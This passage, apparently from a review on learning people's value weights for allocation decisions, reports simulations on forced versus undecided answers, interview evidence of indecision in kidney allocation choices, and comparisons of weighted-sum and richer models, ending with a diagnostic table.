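Flanigan and Si simulated people choosing between candidates with five features to find out how much harm forced answers do. The learner picked its questions actively and assumed a Bradley-Terry model. The simulated people followed that model when they had a clear preference. When undecided, they either tossed a coin, chose by their most important value that clearly favoured one candidate, or chose the candidate most like themselves. Flanigan and Si tested each of these three rules with 40 random sets of weights and set both thresholds at 0.25.

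The errors in the learned weights were between 14% and 24% of the largest possible error. For people who fell back on their most important values, the estimated weight of the top value was too high by 0.13 on average, though this does not necessarily change the ordering.

The effect on decisions was much smaller. The table shows how much value the learned rule lost when it picked one of five candidates. The average loss is relative to the typical gap between the best and worst candidates, and the worst-case loss is relative to the largest possible gap.

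| How undecided people chose | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.5% | 21% |
| Most important value | 1.1% | 17% |
| Candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

One or two values usually dominated the random weights, which probably made good decisions easier. Even so, the results suggest that forced answers are a larger problem for learning a person's priorities than for making decisions that are good most of the time.

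### Letting people say they are undecided

In a second set of simulations, people could report being undecided, and the learner used those reports. With both thresholds at 0.4, the total error in the weights (which can be at most 2) fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions. When people had to choose, the error was still 0.16 after 100 questions, even though the simulated people followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Discarding the undecided answers was worse still, with an error of 0.34 after 100 questions.

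The learner learned at almost the same speed whether people distinguished indifference from conflict or only said that they couldn't decide. Estimating the thresholds along with the weights hardly slowed it down. Forced answers did better only when the thresholds were so high that people were undecided about nearly everything.

An undecided answer restricts the weights more than a plain choice does because it shows that the tallies are close to each other or that both are small. But the simulations probably exaggerate the benefit. The simulated people sometimes made mistakes about conflict but never about indifference. They said they were indifferent exactly when the amount at stake was below the threshold, even if it was very close. Real people are surely less exact. Flanigan and Si add that people may give undecided answers to avoid the effort of deciding, and that the advantage could be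 smaller in surveys that don't choose their questions actively.

Evidence that people can report indecision comes from transcripts of 20 interviews in which participants talked through three kidney allocation decisions each. Eighteen participants showed at least one sign of indecision, such as going back and forth, hedging or correcting themselves, and eight did so on at least two of the three decisions. One participant, who had to choose between a patient with a dependant who would gain 10 years and a patient without dependants who would gain 20, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

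These signs show that many people find such choices hard, though someone may also hedge or correct themselves before making a firm decision. The coin-flip surveys by McElfresh and colleagues are more direct evidence that people use an undecided option when they have one. Neither source shows that the reports follow thresholds like those in the simulations.

### In defence of the simple model

A weighted sum may still predict well enough. Cousins and colleagues compared it with richer models on data from both studies by Boerstler and colleagues, with 15 participants from the first and 40 from the second. They fitted every model to each person separately, training on 70% of the person's answers and testing on the rest.

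Their own two-stage model first transforms each attribute, for example by treating the number of dependants as "none" or "any", and then adds up the results. How it transforms one attribute can depend on another attribute. The researchers also simulated five people who followed such rules and answered 1,000 questions each. The table shows the average share of held-out answers that each model predicted correctly.

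| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated rule-followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The two-stage model had a clear advantage only for the simulated people, whose rules it was designed to represent. For real people, it was at most one percentage point better than logistic regression, and the other flexible models were worse. Flexible models have more to estimate, so they need more answers to do better, and most surveys collect far fewer than the several hundred per person available here. People's inconsistency also limits how well any model can predict their answers.

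Two models can predict a person's answers about equally well but give different accounts of that person's values. For the participant who considered life-years only when a patient had no dependants, the two-stage model predicted 78% of answers and logistic regression 76%. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would have no strong reason to prefer the two-stage model, but using logistic regression would give the wrong account of this person's priorities. Held-out accuracy also can't reveal a concern for fair shares across many decisions, because the held-out questions are about single cases too.

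It therefore makes sense to start with the weighted sum and change it when a specific test fails. If the weights only have to predict routine choices, small departures from the sum may not justify a longer survey. The tests matter more if somebody will publish the weights as an account of a person's values or if one bad decision would be serious.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
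| Answers to the same pair vary, mainly on close calls | Ordinary choice noise | Check that reversals become rarer as the lead in total score grows | Keep the model and repeat the close calls |
| Early answers predict later ones poorly | A change of mind, or fatigue | Repeat pairs at the start and end of each session | Ask for reasons, then give more weight to the later or the earlier answers |
| Choices form cycles | Noise, or a rule such as counting attributes | Compare the number of cycles in each direction | Show people their cycles, and report no ranking if they stand by them |
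| Large trade-offs get less consistent answers than small ones | Noise that grows with the amounts | Use pairs with equal leads and different amounts at stake | Let the noise scale depend on the amounts |
| A value's weight differs between kinds of question | Priorities that depend on context | See whether separate weights predict new answers better | Report an ordering for each context |
| One value wins at any price | Refusal to trade | Raise the price step by step | Treat the value as a constraint |
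| People hesitate although a lot is at stake | Conflict between strong values | Offer an undecided option | Use the undecided answers in the fit |
| The model fits, but people reject the resulting policy | A value that applies to many decisions together | Show the overall results of the policy | Compare whole sets of decisions |
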